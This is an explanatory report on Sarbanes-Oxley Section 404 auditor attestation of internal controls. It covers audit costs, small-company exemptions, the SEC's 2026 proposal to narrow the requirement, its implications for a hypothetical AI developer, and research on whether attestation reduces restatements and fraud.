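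### The conflict minerals audit

U.S. securities law contains a closer precedent for auditing only a process. In 2010, Congress passed a law in response to reports that armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) were financing themselves by selling minerals. The law covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, which manufacturers use in electronics and many other products. Under the SEC's *Final Rule* (2012), companies that need these minerals for their products must disclose each year whether any came from the DRC or a neighboring country. If some did, the company must file a report on its due diligence, meaning the steps it took to trace the minerals. The law calls for an independent private sector audit of that report.

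Companies were unsure what a conflict minerals audit would involve, so the SEC spelled out the audit's objective, according to IAS Plus' *SEC Issues Final Conflict Minerals Rule*. As the Journal of Accountancy summarizes it, the auditor gives an opinion or conclusion on whether the design of the company's due diligence conforms to a recognized framework and whether the company did what it described. The only recognized framework available at the time came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body.

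For example, a phone manufacturer might report that it surveyed 300 suppliers and traced its tantalum to 40 smelters. The auditor can compare this process with the OECD's guidance and inspect the surveys and replies. But the audit's objective does not include finding out where the tantalum came from or who profited from it. If a smelter lied about which mine it bought from, the manufacturer could pass the audit and still reach the wrong conclusion.

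Few companies have obtained this audit. GAO (2016) counted ten that filed audits in 2014 and 2015. The SEC said in its press release on the rule that a company must obtain one if it determines that its products are "DRC conflict free", meaning that the minerals did not finance or benefit armed groups. A federal appeals court later held part of the rule unconstitutional. According to FreightWaves' *GAO releases yearly report on conflict minerals regulation compliance*, the audit then became a requirement for companies that choose to make the claim.

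Even the government had trouble using the audits. Congress had required the Department of Commerce to report on their accuracy by January 2013, but by July 2016 the department had not assessed any of them. Its officials told GAO that they lacked the knowledge, skills or expertise to review the audits or establish best practices.

GAO's *Conflict Minerals* estimates that, for reports filed in 2022, 53% of the companies that performed due diligence could not determine whether their minerals came from the countries concerned. Such a company could follow the OECD's guidance and describe its efforts honestly, and its readers would still not know whether its products had funded a militia. The gap between process and result is wider here than in a Section 404 audit, where the same auditor checks the controls and then the figures.

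### Cunningham's objection

Some critics think that even Section 404 gives too much weight to process. In *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, Lawrence Cunningham (2025), who directs a center for corporate governance at the University of Delaware, told a House subcommittee that effective controls are "neither a necessary nor sufficient condition for financial statement accuracy". He argued that Congress had nevertheless given the audit of controls the same status as the audit of the figures, although investors ultimately need accurate figures. He asked Congress to put the figures first again, and supported a draft bill that would exempt more companies from Section 404(b).

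Cunningham also objects that companies expecting an audit may choose controls that leave good evidence over controls that work better. An auditor can inspect a signed checklist more easily than an experienced accountant's habit of questioning odd transactions. In a 2004 article that he attached to his testimony, Cunningham gives the example of a university proposal to have researchers with grants fill in time sheets. An auditor could verify the hours, but even accurate hours would not show whether the research was any good, and the sheets would encourage researchers to spend more time reading and less writing or teaching.

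He adds that audit teams have sometimes spent so long documenting controls that they had less time for difficult accounting judgments, which often cause restatements. He attributes this claim to practitioners and gives no measurements. He also cites figures suggesting that reports on controls seldom warn investors before a restatement.

The accounting firms EY and Deloitte defended controls audits in letters to the SEC in 2019. According to Cunningham's summary, they argued that these audits can uncover weaknesses that a figures audit might miss, and that investors shouldn't assume a company's controls work because its figures received a clean opinion. Other commenters called the audits an important protection for investors. EY and Deloitte earn fees from this work, but the neglected reconciliation is the kind of weakness they describe, because a figures audit alone might not reveal it.

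The PCAOB already accepts much of Cunningham's premise. It requires auditors to check the figures directly in every integrated audit and to warn readers that controls may miss misstatements. Good controls are still useful evidence about the figures, though not sufficient evidence, because in the audit risk model better controls reduce the chance of an error without eliminating it. Cunningham himself cites research that links material weaknesses to lower-quality reporting and more restatements.

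Controls also affect figures that no one has fully audited. The PCAOB's definition of a material weakness covers interim as well as annual financial statements, but auditors only review quarterly statements, which is much less thorough than auditing them. An investor who buys shares in August based on the June figures therefore depends heavily on the company's controls.

Cunningham is right that an opinion on controls can't substitute for an opinion on figures, but it may still be useful. Whether it justifies the auditors' time depends on how much it improves the figures. His time-sheet example is more persuasive when nobody audits the result, because no later check would reveal that a well-documented process was producing poor work.

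### Management override

Senior managers may be able to bypass any control. The PCAOB defines ICFR as a process that a company's chief executive and chief financial officer design or supervise. These officers answer to investors for the company's results and may gain from better ones. A control can stop a clerk from inventing a sale because the clerk lacks the authority to approve it, but it is much less likely to stop the person who grants that authority.

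Suppose the software company is about to miss its revenue forecast. On the last day of December, the finance chief tells an employee to add $6 million of revenue to the ledger by hand. In January, the reconciliation shows that the ledger is $6 million higher than the billing system. The control has caught the difference, but the finance chief tells the accountant that it is a large contract the billing department has not yet entered. She writes this down, and the chief accountant signs the reconciliation. An auditor who later reads the file will find a completed reconciliation with an explanation, and will have to ask for the contract to discover that it doesn't exist.

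WorldCom's senior managers carried out a far larger deception, which the company's internal auditors exposed. Internal auditors are more likely to expose deception by managers if they can take their findings to the board's audit committee without going through those managers.

Companies can make it harder for managers to override controls. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider controls over late or unusual ledger entries, related-party transactions, and significant estimates. It also mentions controls that reduce the pressure on managers to falsify results. For example, a company might stop tying a finance chief's bonus to a single quarter's revenue. At a small company, where senior managers perform many of the checks themselves, the audit committee may need to oversee their work in more detail. According to the PCAOB, such safeguards can reduce the risk of override but not eliminate it.

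The auditor can also look for override directly. The SEC's *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* urges auditors to consider how managers could commit or conceal fraud, and warns against concentrating on honest errors. Evidence from outside the company is especially valuable, because managers have less power over it. The finance chief can tell the accountant what to write in the reconciliation, but if the auditor asks the supposed customer to confirm the $6 million contract, the finance chief needs the customer's help to hide the fraud. If the customer helps, the fraud may still succeed, because neither good controls nor direct checks on the figures can reliably defeat collusion between managers and outsiders.

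## What does auditor attestation cost, and why are so many companies exempt?

When a company first becomes subject to Section 404(b), its annual audit bill probably rises by a few hundred thousand dollars, and it also has to spend money on its own staff and software. These amounts are minor for a company with billions in revenue but a serious expense for one with no profits and $20 million in sales. For this reason Congress and the SEC have exempted more and more small companies. In 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt some very large ones too.

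### Why nobody knows the exact fee

Public companies disclose how much they pay their auditors, but not how much of that is for the opinion on controls. The auditor may not know either, because a single test, such as repeating the software company's May revenue reconciliation, can support both that opinion and the one on the financial statements. Any division of the test's cost between the two would be arbitrary. The cost of attestation is the cost of the work the auditor would skip if nobody wanted an opinion on controls, and no one can observe which work that is.

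GAO therefore measured how much total audit fees rose at companies that lost their exemption. From SEC data on 8,085 public companies, it identified 539 that became subject to Section 404(b) between 2020 and 2022, excluding any that had bought an attestation voluntarily or had been subject before. It drew 34 US companies at random from each of the three years and obtained fee data for 98 of the 102.

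The median increase was $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption, compared with $80,000 the year before and $47,000 the year after. The increase the year before may partly reflect preparation, since audit committee members and others told GAO that some exempt companies pay their auditor to examine their controls before they have to.

Audit fees also rise as a company grows, whether or not it is exempt. To allow for this, GAO ran a regression on the 96 companies that reported revenue, using their figures for 2019 to 2023. In simplified form, the model is:

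log(audit fee) = β × log(revenue) + Ω × status + year effect + company effect + error

Status is 1 if the company is subject to Section 404(b) that year and 0 if it is exempt. β measures how fees rise with revenue. The year effect accounts for changes that affected every company that year, such as inflation, and the company effect accounts for lasting differences between companies. Ω measures the remaining difference in fees between exempt and nonexempt years. GAO estimated that fees were 19% higher when companies were not exempt.

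GAO warns that neither result applies to US public companies in general. Its sample contains no company that stayed exempt throughout, and companies that lose their exemption are usually growing. Some may be buying other businesses or opening foreign offices, which makes an audit more expensive in ways that revenue doesn't fully capture, so the regression would include part of that expense in the cost of attestation. If a company paid for controls work a year early, though, the measured increase is too small, because its fee had already risen before it lost its exemption.

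Other recent estimates are of a similar size. In 2019 the SEC put the total cost of attestation at $210,000 per company per year. It also cited a 2017 study that estimated attestation raises audit fees by 8.8%, or about $100,000, not counting spending on outside consultants or the company's own staff. All these figures come mostly from companies near the exemption thresholds, so they are a poor guide to what a company with $50 billion in revenue pays.

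### Costs before and after 2007

Attestation was much more expensive at first. A study cited by GAO found that audit fees rose by more than 50% at companies that lost their exemption between 2004 and 2007, in the year of the change. Over the same period, fees rose by about 8% at companies already subject to the requirement.

In 2011 SEC staff reported a statistically significant fall in compliance costs after the PCAOB's 2007 reform. It is hard to know how much of this the new standard caused, because costs would probably have fallen under the old one too. A company documents its controls from scratch only once, and its employees and auditor get faster with practice.

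Costs may have risen again since then. One audit committee member told GAO that between 2012 and 2024, the hours their company's auditor spent testing controls rose from 3,000 to 8,000, and audit fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member said the company had not grown in proportion and blamed the PCAOB. Several industry groups said PCAOB inspectors now raise more minor problems and expect more documentation. PCAOB officials replied that the standard has not changed since 2007 and that they have applied it consistently. But audits under an unchanged standard can become more expensive if auditors respond to each critical inspection by testing more, as some commenters feared when the PCAOB adopted it. One company's account is not enough to show whether costs have risen generally, or why.

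### Costs inside the company

The company's employees also spend time on Section 404. They write down how each control works, test it, retrieve documents for the auditor, and travel to other offices to do the same. The company's own costs are even harder to isolate than the auditor's fee. The software company would want a billing system that rejects duplicate invoices even without Section 404, so only part of the system's price, if any, is a compliance cost.

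Protiviti, a consulting firm, surveys companies about their internal spending on all Sarbanes-Oxley compliance. GAO reports these averages from Protiviti's 2023 survey, which had more than 500 respondents.

| Type of company | Average internal cost per year |
|---|---|
| One location | About $700,000 |
| Ten or more locations | About $1.6 million |
| Revenue of $1 billion to $10 billion | $1 million to $1.3 million |
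| Revenue above $10 billion | About $1.8 million |

Larger companies spend more, but far less in proportion to their size. Spending $1 million takes 0.1% of revenue at a company with $1 billion in revenue, while spending $1.8 million takes 0.009% at a company with $20 billion. Much of the work is the same at any size, because even a small company needs someone to document how it closes its books each month. GAO also reviewed two studies that found smaller companies paying more for Section 404 as a share of their assets.

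An exemption from Section 404(b) removes only some of these costs, since management must still assess the controls under Section 404(a). A representative of one exempt biotechnology company told GAO that losing the exemption would raise its audit fees from $500,000 to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs, some of them one-time. The company made this forecast itself and had an interest in keeping the exemption. But the combined increase of $900,000 could pay for several scientists at a business that has no product to sell yet.

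### Companies that stay below the threshold

Economists can also estimate the cost from what companies give up to avoid it. If crossing the threshold of $75 million in public float is expensive, some companies will hold their float down, for example by selling fewer shares to outsiders. More companies will then have a float of $74 million than of $76 million, when the numbers would otherwise be about equal. Economists call this bunching. The more value companies sacrifice to stay below the threshold, the more they must expect to lose by crossing it.

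Michael Ewens, Kairong Xiao and Ting Xu used this method in a 2024 paper. According to Allen (2025), in *Testimony of Abigail M. Allen, on Behalf of Coauthors*, their results imply a net cost of 1.8% of market value for companies near the $75 million threshold, or $1.35 million for a company worth $75 million. That total reflects the years a company expects to keep paying after it crosses the threshold, and is equivalent to about $132,000 a year. Near the $700 million threshold, where a company loses its status as an emerging growth company, the estimate is also 1.8%, or about $870,000 a year.

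These estimates include more than the cost of the attestation. A company that crosses the $75 million line must also file its reports sooner, and one that stops being an emerging growth company loses several other kinds of relief. The method also measures the cost as managers see it. Managers have little reason to count the benefit that more trustworthy accounts bring to investors in general, and some may avoid an audit of their controls because they don't want the controls examined.

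The same caution applies to voluntary attestation. An exempt company can still hire its auditor to attest to its controls, but the SEC estimates that fewer than 6% did so in 2024. Most managers evidently think attestation is not worth the money to their own company, but it may still be worth the money to investors as a whole.

### Research at young companies

Allen, an accounting professor at Brigham Young University, testified to a House subcommittee about a less visible cost. She and two coauthors studied companies that were raising money to grow but were not yet profitable, which they call young life-cycle firms. Such firms need not be small, as those in the study had an average market value of $564 million in the year Section 404(b) took effect. The researchers compared them with mature companies that also became subject to the requirement and with young companies that were exempt.

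After Section 404(b) took effect, the young companies spent less on research and development and obtained fewer patents. Those patents led to less follow-on work by others and covered a narrower range of technologies. The researchers did not find similar harm at mature companies.

The researchers suggest two explanations. First, compliance spending leaves less money for research, which matters more to a company that is short of cash. Second, controls change how people work. Exploratory research depends on employees being able to make quick decisions, try odd ideas and fail, but a company preparing for a controls audit tends to centralize decisions and formalize procedures. The researchers favor the second explanation in part because the type of patent changed even after they accounted for lower research spending.

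They also found no evidence of better financial reporting at the young companies, although mature companies did seem to benefit. Allen proposes that regulators consider a company's stage of development as well as its size when deciding whether to exempt it.

The study is less informative about the present because companies with a float of at least $75 million first had to comply in 2004, under the PCAOB's original standard, when costs were highest. The explanation about working habits is also an inference from patents, since the researchers did not observe laboratories. Still, the description fits an AI developer that spends more than it earns and depends on exploratory research, even one worth far more than $564 million. The fee would hardly matter to a developer that large, so any harm would have to come from the change in how people work.

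### The exemptions of 2010, 2012 and 2020

The smallest public companies never had to comply with Section 404(b). After the SEC adopted its rules in 2003, it repeatedly postponed the requirement for companies with a float below $75 million. Congress permanently exempted them in 2010 through the Dodd-Frank Act, which added Section 404(c). That section exempts any company that is neither an accelerated filer nor a large accelerated filer. The SEC defines both categories, so it can change who is exempt by changing the definitions.

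Congress also asked the SEC how to reduce the burden on companies with a float between $75 million and $250 million. SEC staff replied in 2011 that they did not recommend exempting these companies. The staff had found that auditors' tests generally revealed control deficiencies that management had not disclosed.

In 2012 Congress passed the Jumpstart Our Business Startups Act, which created the temporary exemption for emerging growth companies. Congress wanted to persuade more companies to go public by letting them take on the costs gradually.

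In 2018 the SEC raised the float limit for "smaller reporting companies", which may disclose less, from $75 million to $250 million, but did not change the attestation rules. Some smaller reporting companies therefore still needed an attestation. In 2020 the SEC exempted those with less than $100 million in annual revenue, reasoning that they have little income and must pay for an attestation with money they could otherwise invest or use to hire people. Biotechnology companies were among the main beneficiaries. One had told the SEC that it would save about $1 million in 2020 and spend it on research.

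According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC's Carve-Out from SOX 404(b) for Low-Revenue Companies* (2020), advocates of auditor attestation saw it as a critical protection for investors, while many supporters of deregulation strongly opposed it. The SEC exempted only some smaller reporting companies because it feared that exempting all of them would make financial statements less reliable. It also added a box to the cover of the annual report to show whether the filing includes an auditor's attestation.

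### The SEC's 2026 proposal

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to merge its overlapping filer categories into two. Only large accelerated filers would still need an attestation. To become one, a company would need a float of at least $2 billion (up from $700 million) in two consecutive years. The SEC would base the float on the average share price over ten trading days, so that a brief jump could not push a company over the threshold.

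The company would also need to have been reporting to the SEC for 60 consecutive months, up from 12. The SEC calls this period seasoning, and the requirement would apply "regardless of public float".

About 81% of the companies that file with the SEC would then be exempt, although they account for only 6.5% of total public float. The SEC counts 1,596 newly exempt companies, about 60% of those that need an attestation now. At the SEC's 2019 estimate of $210,000 per company, they would save about $335 million a year in total. The savings could be higher, since these companies are larger than the ones that estimate covered.

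The SEC gives two main reasons. When it created the large accelerated filer category in 2005, the $700 million threshold covered about 18% of companies and nearly 95% of the market's float. Share prices have risen so much since then that the same threshold now covers 35% of companies, and a threshold of $2 billion would roughly restore the original proportions. The SEC also wants more companies to go public and stay public. The number filing annual reports on its domestic forms fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024, and the SEC considers the cost of regulation one of the causes.

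It acknowledges that investors would lose some assurance. An auditor of an exempt company's figures would still have to learn how the relevant controls work, but wouldn't have to test whether all of them operate effectively.

The SEC had not adopted the proposal by late November 2026. Two law firm publications from that month, Seyfarth's *Less Is More?* (2026) and A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), still treat it as a proposal. A&O Shearman notes that the SEC expects to issue final rules in early 2027. The firm also doubts that the changes would survive a new administration.

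### Comments on the proposal

Public comments were divided, according to an overview on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles. Many commenters, including some who opposed other parts of the plan, liked the simpler categories and the steadier way of measuring float. Commenters disagreed mainly about the $2 billion threshold, the seasoning period and the wider exemption from attestation.

Supporters of exemption said that attestation diverts money from investment and innovation at small and midsize companies. Some submitted research on the earlier exemption for low-revenue companies. It found that newly exempt companies issued more shares and invested more, with no detectable decline in reporting quality. The researchers cautioned against extending these findings.

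The argument about burden weakens as companies grow. For a company with a float of $1.5 billion, GAO's median increase of $219,000 is about 0.015% of the float. The SEC concedes that the relative burden could be smaller for these companies, but argues that the benefit may be smaller too, since larger companies tend to have better controls and more analysts watching them.

AFREF (2026), the education fund of the advocacy coalition Americans for Financial Reform, urged the SEC to abandon the plan. It argued that the changes would harm investors and raise companies' cost of capital, the return investors demand for providing money. Some evidence from emerging growth companies supports this. GAO cites research showing that their shares were more underpriced when first sold to the public than the shares of similar companies that went public before the 2012 Act. If a company sells shares at $20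 and they trade at $25 the same day, it has raised less money than it could have. But emerging growth companies disclose less in several ways, so the missing attestation may explain little of the difference.

AFREF also doubts that the plan would bring more companies to the stock market. Allen's summary of the research gives this view some support. She cites a recent study that found companies are less likely to go public when regulation costs more. But the study also estimated that repealing the whole Sarbanes-Oxley Act might change the annual number of new listings by only 0.01%. Many of the companies that might go public are already exempt from the Act's most expensive parts.

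George Georgiev, a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simpler categories but opposes the plan as drafted. Georgiev (2026) objects to the SEC's emphasis on the 93.5% of float that would remain covered, because it treats the market as a single portfolio. An investor in one exempt company gains nothing from an audit of another company's controls. Georgiev also questions whether Congress, when it let the SEC define filer categories, meant to let it exempt most public companies from a duty Congress had created.

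Georgiev's most striking examples are large companies that the plan would exempt because they have reported to the SEC under their own names for less than 60 months. One is GE Vernova, an energy equipment company that General Electric spun off, which has a public float of $144 billion, revenue of about $38 billion and some 75,000 employees. Its auditor already gives an opinion on its controls. Another is Reddit, with a float of $21 billion. Georgiev asks the SEC to let such companies keep their present status and to set a much shorter period for future large spin-offs.

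This is a strong objection. These companies can easily afford an attestation and have already paid the start-up costs, so the usual case for exemption does not apply to them. The SEC asked commenters whether the largest new companies should have to comply sooner, so it may change this part of the plan.

### What seasoning would mean for an AI developer

Suppose a large AI developer with several billion dollars in revenue goes public in June 2027, and outside investors hold $300 billion of its shares. Its fiscal year ends on 31 December. Under the present rules, it would become a large accelerated filer at the end of 2028, after eighteen months of reporting and one annual report. Its auditor would give an opinion on its controls as of that date, and investors would read that opinion in early 2029.

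If the SEC adopts the proposal unchanged, the developer would reach 60 months in June 2032. The first required opinion would cover its controls as of 31 December 2032 and appear in early 2033, four years later than under the present rules. Until then, investors would have audited financial statements and management's own assessment of the controls. The developer could buy an attestation voluntarily, and large investors might press it to.

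How a developer comes to market would also matter. If it belonged to a company that had been public for decades, the parent would already have passed the 60 months, and the attestation would cover the group's accounts, including the developer's. If the parent then spun the developer off, the 60 months would start over for the new company.

Under either set of rules, the attestation would cover only the developer's financial reporting. The auditor might test how the developer divides its computing bills between research expenses and the cost of serving customers, because a large error could distort the income statement. But Section 404 would not require anyone to test how the developer records the share of its chips running internal research agents, or the share of its research done by AI systems.

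## Does auditor attestation make reported numbers more reliable?

Attestation can make a company's figures more reliable only if the auditor finds the weak controls, the company then repairs them, and the repaired controls stop errors that an ordinary audit of the figures would have missed. Researchers have shown that auditors find some weak controls, though often too late to warn investors. There is less evidence that companies then improve their controls, and several studies of small companies have found no reduction in misstatements.

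### Why restatement rates are hard to compare

The simplest test is to compare restatement rates at companies with and without attestation. The SEC did this in 2019, and GAO reproduces the results, which show the percentage of companies in each category that materially restated their accounts for a given year.

| Type of company | Attestation required | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
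| Non-accelerated filers, excluding emerging growth companies | No | 3.3% | 2.6% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Emerging growth companies | No | 4.9% | 4.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Accelerated filers, excluding emerging growth companies | Yes | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Large accelerated filers | Yes | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

Comparing restatement rates between groups of filers does not show how much attestation helps, because the companies differ in other ways. The rates for non-accelerated filers (2.5%) and accelerated filers (2.7%) would suggest that it does nothing, while the rates for emerging growth companies (4.0%) and large accelerated filers (1.5%) would suggest that it prevents more than half of all restatements. But emerging growth companies are generally young, and many are still building their accounting systems. Large companies have bigger finance departments and would probably restate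 less often even if no auditor tested their controls.

A restatement also requires someone to discover the error. An auditor who tests controls may prevent some errors and expose others, so attestation could reduce errors while increasing restatements. All four rates are lowest for 2016, perhaps partly because some errors in that year's accounts had not yet been discovered.

The mix of companies also changes. In 2021, exempt companies made up 49% of filers but issued 77% of restatements. Special purpose acquisition companies, which have no business of their own and raise money to buy one, issued 60% of those restatements. Some restated twice because of how they had accounted for warrants and redeemable shares.

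GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) compared exempt companies that voluntarily bought an attestation with exempt companies that did not. From 2005 to 2011, an average of 7.5% of the volunteers restated each year, compared with 8.9% of the others. Comparing only exempt companies removes some of the difference in size, but managers who pay for an attestation they don't need are probably already confident in their controls. There were also few volunteers (80 in 2005, of which seven restated), and by 2011 the gap between the two groups had disappeared.

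Another problem is that managers and auditors often conclude that controls were ineffective only after an error surfaces, which is too late to warn investors. In a 2024 report that GAO cites, the Center for Audit Quality, an association of audit firms, found that 97% of the control reports companies issued within a year of announcing a material restatement disclosed a material weakness. Yet reports of ineffective controls did not predict restatements.

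### Do auditors find weak controls in time?

Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, dealt with the timing problem by reading the control reports that companies had originally issued with figures they later restated. All the companies in the sample had weak controls when they published those figures, but only 32.4% reported a material weakness at the time. The others and their auditors reported that the controls were effective. The share that reported weaknesses in time fell over the period.

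Incentives seem to affect whether companies report weaknesses. Companies were less likely to report one if they needed outside capital, were larger, or paid their auditors more for non-audit services. They were more likely to report one if the auditor had put in more effort, or if they had recently changed auditors or managers. This may be partly because a new auditor has no earlier clean opinion to defend.

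A smaller 2023 study by Camélia Radu and Aline Segalin Zanella, which GAO summarizes, had a similar result. It examined 106 companies subject to attestation, 53 that restated their financial statements and 53 that did not. Auditors had given adverse control opinions to 34% of the restating companies, either while the figures were wrong or in the year before. The other 66% had received clean opinions, which the auditors revised after the problem became public. Among companies that did not restate, the rate of adverse opinions was 28.3 percentage points lower, or about 6%.

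Auditors therefore missed most of the problems, but an adverse opinion is still informative. Suppose 20 of 1,000 companies will restate, a rate of 2%, which lies between the SEC's averages for accelerated and large accelerated filers. If Radu and Segalin Zanella's percentages apply, about 7 of those 20 will have an adverse opinion, and so will about 55 of the 980 that won't restate. The chance of a restatement is then about 11% after an adverse opinion (7 out of 62) and about 1.4% after a clean one, a difference of about eight times. Most companies with an adverse opinion won't restate, but their controls may still be weak, because a weak control doesn't always let an error through.

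Studies of restating companies also leave out cases where an auditor finds a weakness and the company fixes it before any error reaches the accounts, because there is then nothing to restate. The 32% and 34% figures therefore probably understate how often auditors find weak controls in time.

Managers might have found and reported the same weaknesses without an auditor, although SEC staff doubted this in 2011, when they advised against exempting more companies from attestation. GAO lists the staff's study among several that found higher restatement rates at exempt companies.

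Kinney and Shepardson (2011), in *Do Control Effectiveness Disclosures Require SOX 404(b) Internal Control Audits?*, came to a different view of small companies. From late 2004, the SEC required US companies with a float of at least $75 million to provide both a management report and an auditor's attestation. Smaller companies needed only a management report, from late 2007. Using data from 2003 to 2008, Kinney and Shepardson found that many more small companies disclosed material weaknesses when they had their first controls audit. But disclosures rose by a similar amount when exempt companies published their first management reports, without a controls audit or the large increase in fees.

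One study concluded that management reports and an ordinary audit of the figures may be a cost-effective alternative for small companies. But similar increases in reported control weaknesses at exempt and audited companies don't prove that managers found everything an auditor would have found. By 2007, managers at exempt companies had also had three years to learn from other companies' audits.

Many managers report control problems even when no auditor has tested for them. According to Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures*, 36.1% of the companies that published only a management assessment in 2015 reported ineffective controls, compared with 5.3% of larger companies. Larger companies may have better controls, or they may fix problems before year-end because they expect an audit. Their auditors may also miss some weaknesses. The percentages alone don't show which of these explanations apply.

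### Do companies repair their controls?

Other exempt companies have weak controls but report them as effective. *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates what this misreporting cost between 2007 and 2014. Exempt companies saved a total of $388 million in audit fees, but the paper attributes $719 million of lower operating performance to the misreporting companies' failure to repair their controls. A company with unreliable records may, for example, order too much inventory or fail to collect money that customers owe. Investors were also slow to learn of the problems, which delayed a $935 million fall in the companies' market value.

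The two costs should not simply be added, because worse performance is a loss to a company's owners, while overpricing a share mostly transfers money from buyer to seller. Even so, the lost performance alone is almost twice the savings in fees. Shareholders of all exempt companies shared those savings, but the losses fell on shareholders of the minority that misreported.

The estimate depends on identifying the misreporting companies correctly, which is difficult when no auditor has tested their controls. It also assumes that weak controls caused the poor performance. Bad managers might both neglect the controls and run the business badly, in which case an auditor's report would fix only part of the problem.

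Most companies that get an attestation believe it has helped. GAO estimated from a survey that 80% saw a benefit to the quality of their controls, 53% to their financial reporting, and 46% to their ability to prevent and detect fraud. The gap between 80% and 53% suggests that managers don't assume better controls always mean better figures. However, only about a quarter of the companies surveyed responded, and managers who have paid for attestation for years may not want to call it a waste.

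In 2013, the PCAOB disclosed that 15% of the controls audits it had inspected were ineffective (Schroeder and Shepardson, 2016, *Do SOX 404 Control Audits and Management Assessments Improve Overall Internal Control*). A company that passes such an audit has little reason to change anything. Cunningham objects that even a thorough audit may lead a company to choose controls that are easy to audit over controls that work better.

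### Misstatements at small companies

To measure how attestation affects misstatements, researchers look for similar companies, only some of which need an attestation. The $75 million threshold is useful because a company with a float of $76 million usually resembles one with a float of $74 million, so attestation is a plausible cause of any difference in the quality of their accounts.

Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, studied the years when smaller companies could delay compliance. He found that Section 404 made reported earnings more conservative, meaning that companies recorded likely losses sooner or likely gains later. He also found that compliance reduced the market value of small companies, so its costs appear to have exceeded its benefits for them.

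Conservative earnings aren't necessarily accurate, since a company could always expect twice the losses it suffers. The change is also hard to attribute to the auditor alone, because US companies above the threshold had to produce their first management report and obtain their first attestation in the same year. Iliev also examined foreign companies with a float below $700 million, which could delay the attestation but not the management report.

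Studies of later years have been less favorable to attestation. On Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, Jenny McCallen and three colleagues report finding no evidence that attestation reduced restatements or abnormal accruals at companies with a float between $25 million and $125 million from 2004 to 2015. Accruals are revenues and costs that a company records before or after the cash changes hands, and unusually large ones can mean that managers are moving profits from one year to another. The researchers also cite a 2019 study by Bhaskar, Schroeder and Shepardson, which found lower reporting quality at companies subject to attestation.

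McCallen and her colleagues also looked for evidence that an auditor's involvement makes a reported weakness a better predictor of a later restatement, and found none. In a 2019 study that GAO cites, however, Binod Guragi and Paul Hutchinson found a stronger relationship between weaknesses and restatements at companies subject to attestation, so researchers have not settled this point.

Some companies deliberately keep their float below $75 million, which weakens any comparison around that threshold. If managers who are worried about their controls avoid crossing it, the exempt group will contain more companies with poor controls. But this bias would make attestation look more effective than it is, so it can't easily explain why McCallen and her colleagues found no benefit.

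In *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers*, McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues (2019, revised 2024) studied the SEC's 2020 exemption for companies with less than $100 million in revenue. They compared companies below the threshold with companies just above it, using difference-in-differences, which measures how much one group changed relative to the other. They found no evidence that the exemption increased material weaknesses, misstatements or abnormal accruals among exempt companies.

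The result for material weaknesses is the least convincing, because an exempt company no longer has an auditor looking for them. The result for misstatements is stronger, although some errors take years to be discovered. Many exempt companies have little revenue to misstate, so the finding may not apply to a company with thousands of customers.

Restatements are so rare that a study can easily miss a real effect. Suppose attestation reduced the annual rate of material restatements from 2.7% to 2%, preventing about a quarter of them. Researchers would need about 7,300 annual observations in each group, even if all were independent, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A study limited to companies near a threshold may not have that many.

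Management's own assessment may account for some of the improvement credited to auditors. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* compares companies with market values below $150 million. The likelihood of a material misstatement fell more at those exempt from auditor attestation, once they had to assess their own controls, than at those already subject to it. This suggests that management assessment under Section 404(a) can help without auditor attestation under Section 404(b). But the exempt companies were assessing their controls for the first time and may have had more to fix, so the comparison doesn't rule out a further benefit from attestation.

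### Fraud

Restatements are weak evidence about fraud because most correct honest mistakes. GAO reports that about 3% of all restatements from 2013 to 2022 involved fraud, as did 7% of material ones.

Dain Donelson, Matthew Ege and John McInnis studied fraud directly, using lawsuits and enforcement actions from 2005 to 2010. GAO reports that auditors had disclosed material weaknesses before 36 of the study's 127 frauds, or 28%. By comparison, McCombs School of Business' *Sarbanes-Oxley Is a Warning System for Fraud* reports that 11% of all auditors' opinions from 2004 to 2007 disclosed material weaknesses. Companies with material weaknesses were also more likely to turn out to have committed fraud within the next three years. But investors received no such warning before the other 91 frauds.

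Weak controls may make fraud easier, but dishonest managers may also neglect controls or hire people who won't question them. Regulators and lawyers might look more closely at companies with adverse opinions and so discover more of their frauds. Investors can treat an adverse opinion as a warning whichever explanation is right, but repairing the controls would prevent fraud only if the weak controls were helping to cause it.

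### The bank rule of 1991

Before Sarbanes-Oxley, Congress imposed a similar requirement on banks through the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 (FDICIA), which followed a crisis in which more than a thousand banks failed. The act required managers of banks with at least $500 million in assets to report on their controls over financial reporting, and an outside accountant to attest to the report. Regulators raised the threshold to $1 billion in 2005, according to *Impact of FDICIA internal controls on bank risk taking*. The attestation was weaker than a Section 404 audit because, according to BankersOnline, the accountant gave a conclusion only on management's claims, not directly on the controls.

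*How Does Internal Control Regulation Affect Financial Reporting?* (Altamuro and Beatty, 2009) compares banks subject to the rule with exempt banks over the seven years before and after the law. It looks especially at the loan-loss provision, the amount a bank deducts from its profit for loans it expects borrowers not to repay. A bank that deducts too much in a good year can deduct less in a bad year, which makes its profits look steadier. After 1991, provisions at the regulated banks tracked actual losses more closely, and the banks' earnings became better predictors of their future cash flows.

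The improvement was larger in the first three quarters of the year than in the fourth, when auditors are more involved and can catch errors themselves. This is some of the best evidence that internal controls caused the improvement, because controls should matter most when auditors are least involved.

The regulated banks' earnings also became less conservative, apparently because the banks held fewer unsupported reserves. Iliev found that Section 404 made earnings more conservative, so the two laws seem to have had opposite effects on this measure. Altamuro and Beatty acknowledge that whether the bank rule improved reporting depends on how one defines quality. Someone who wants accurate figures would prefer a provision that matches actual losses to one that is only cautious.

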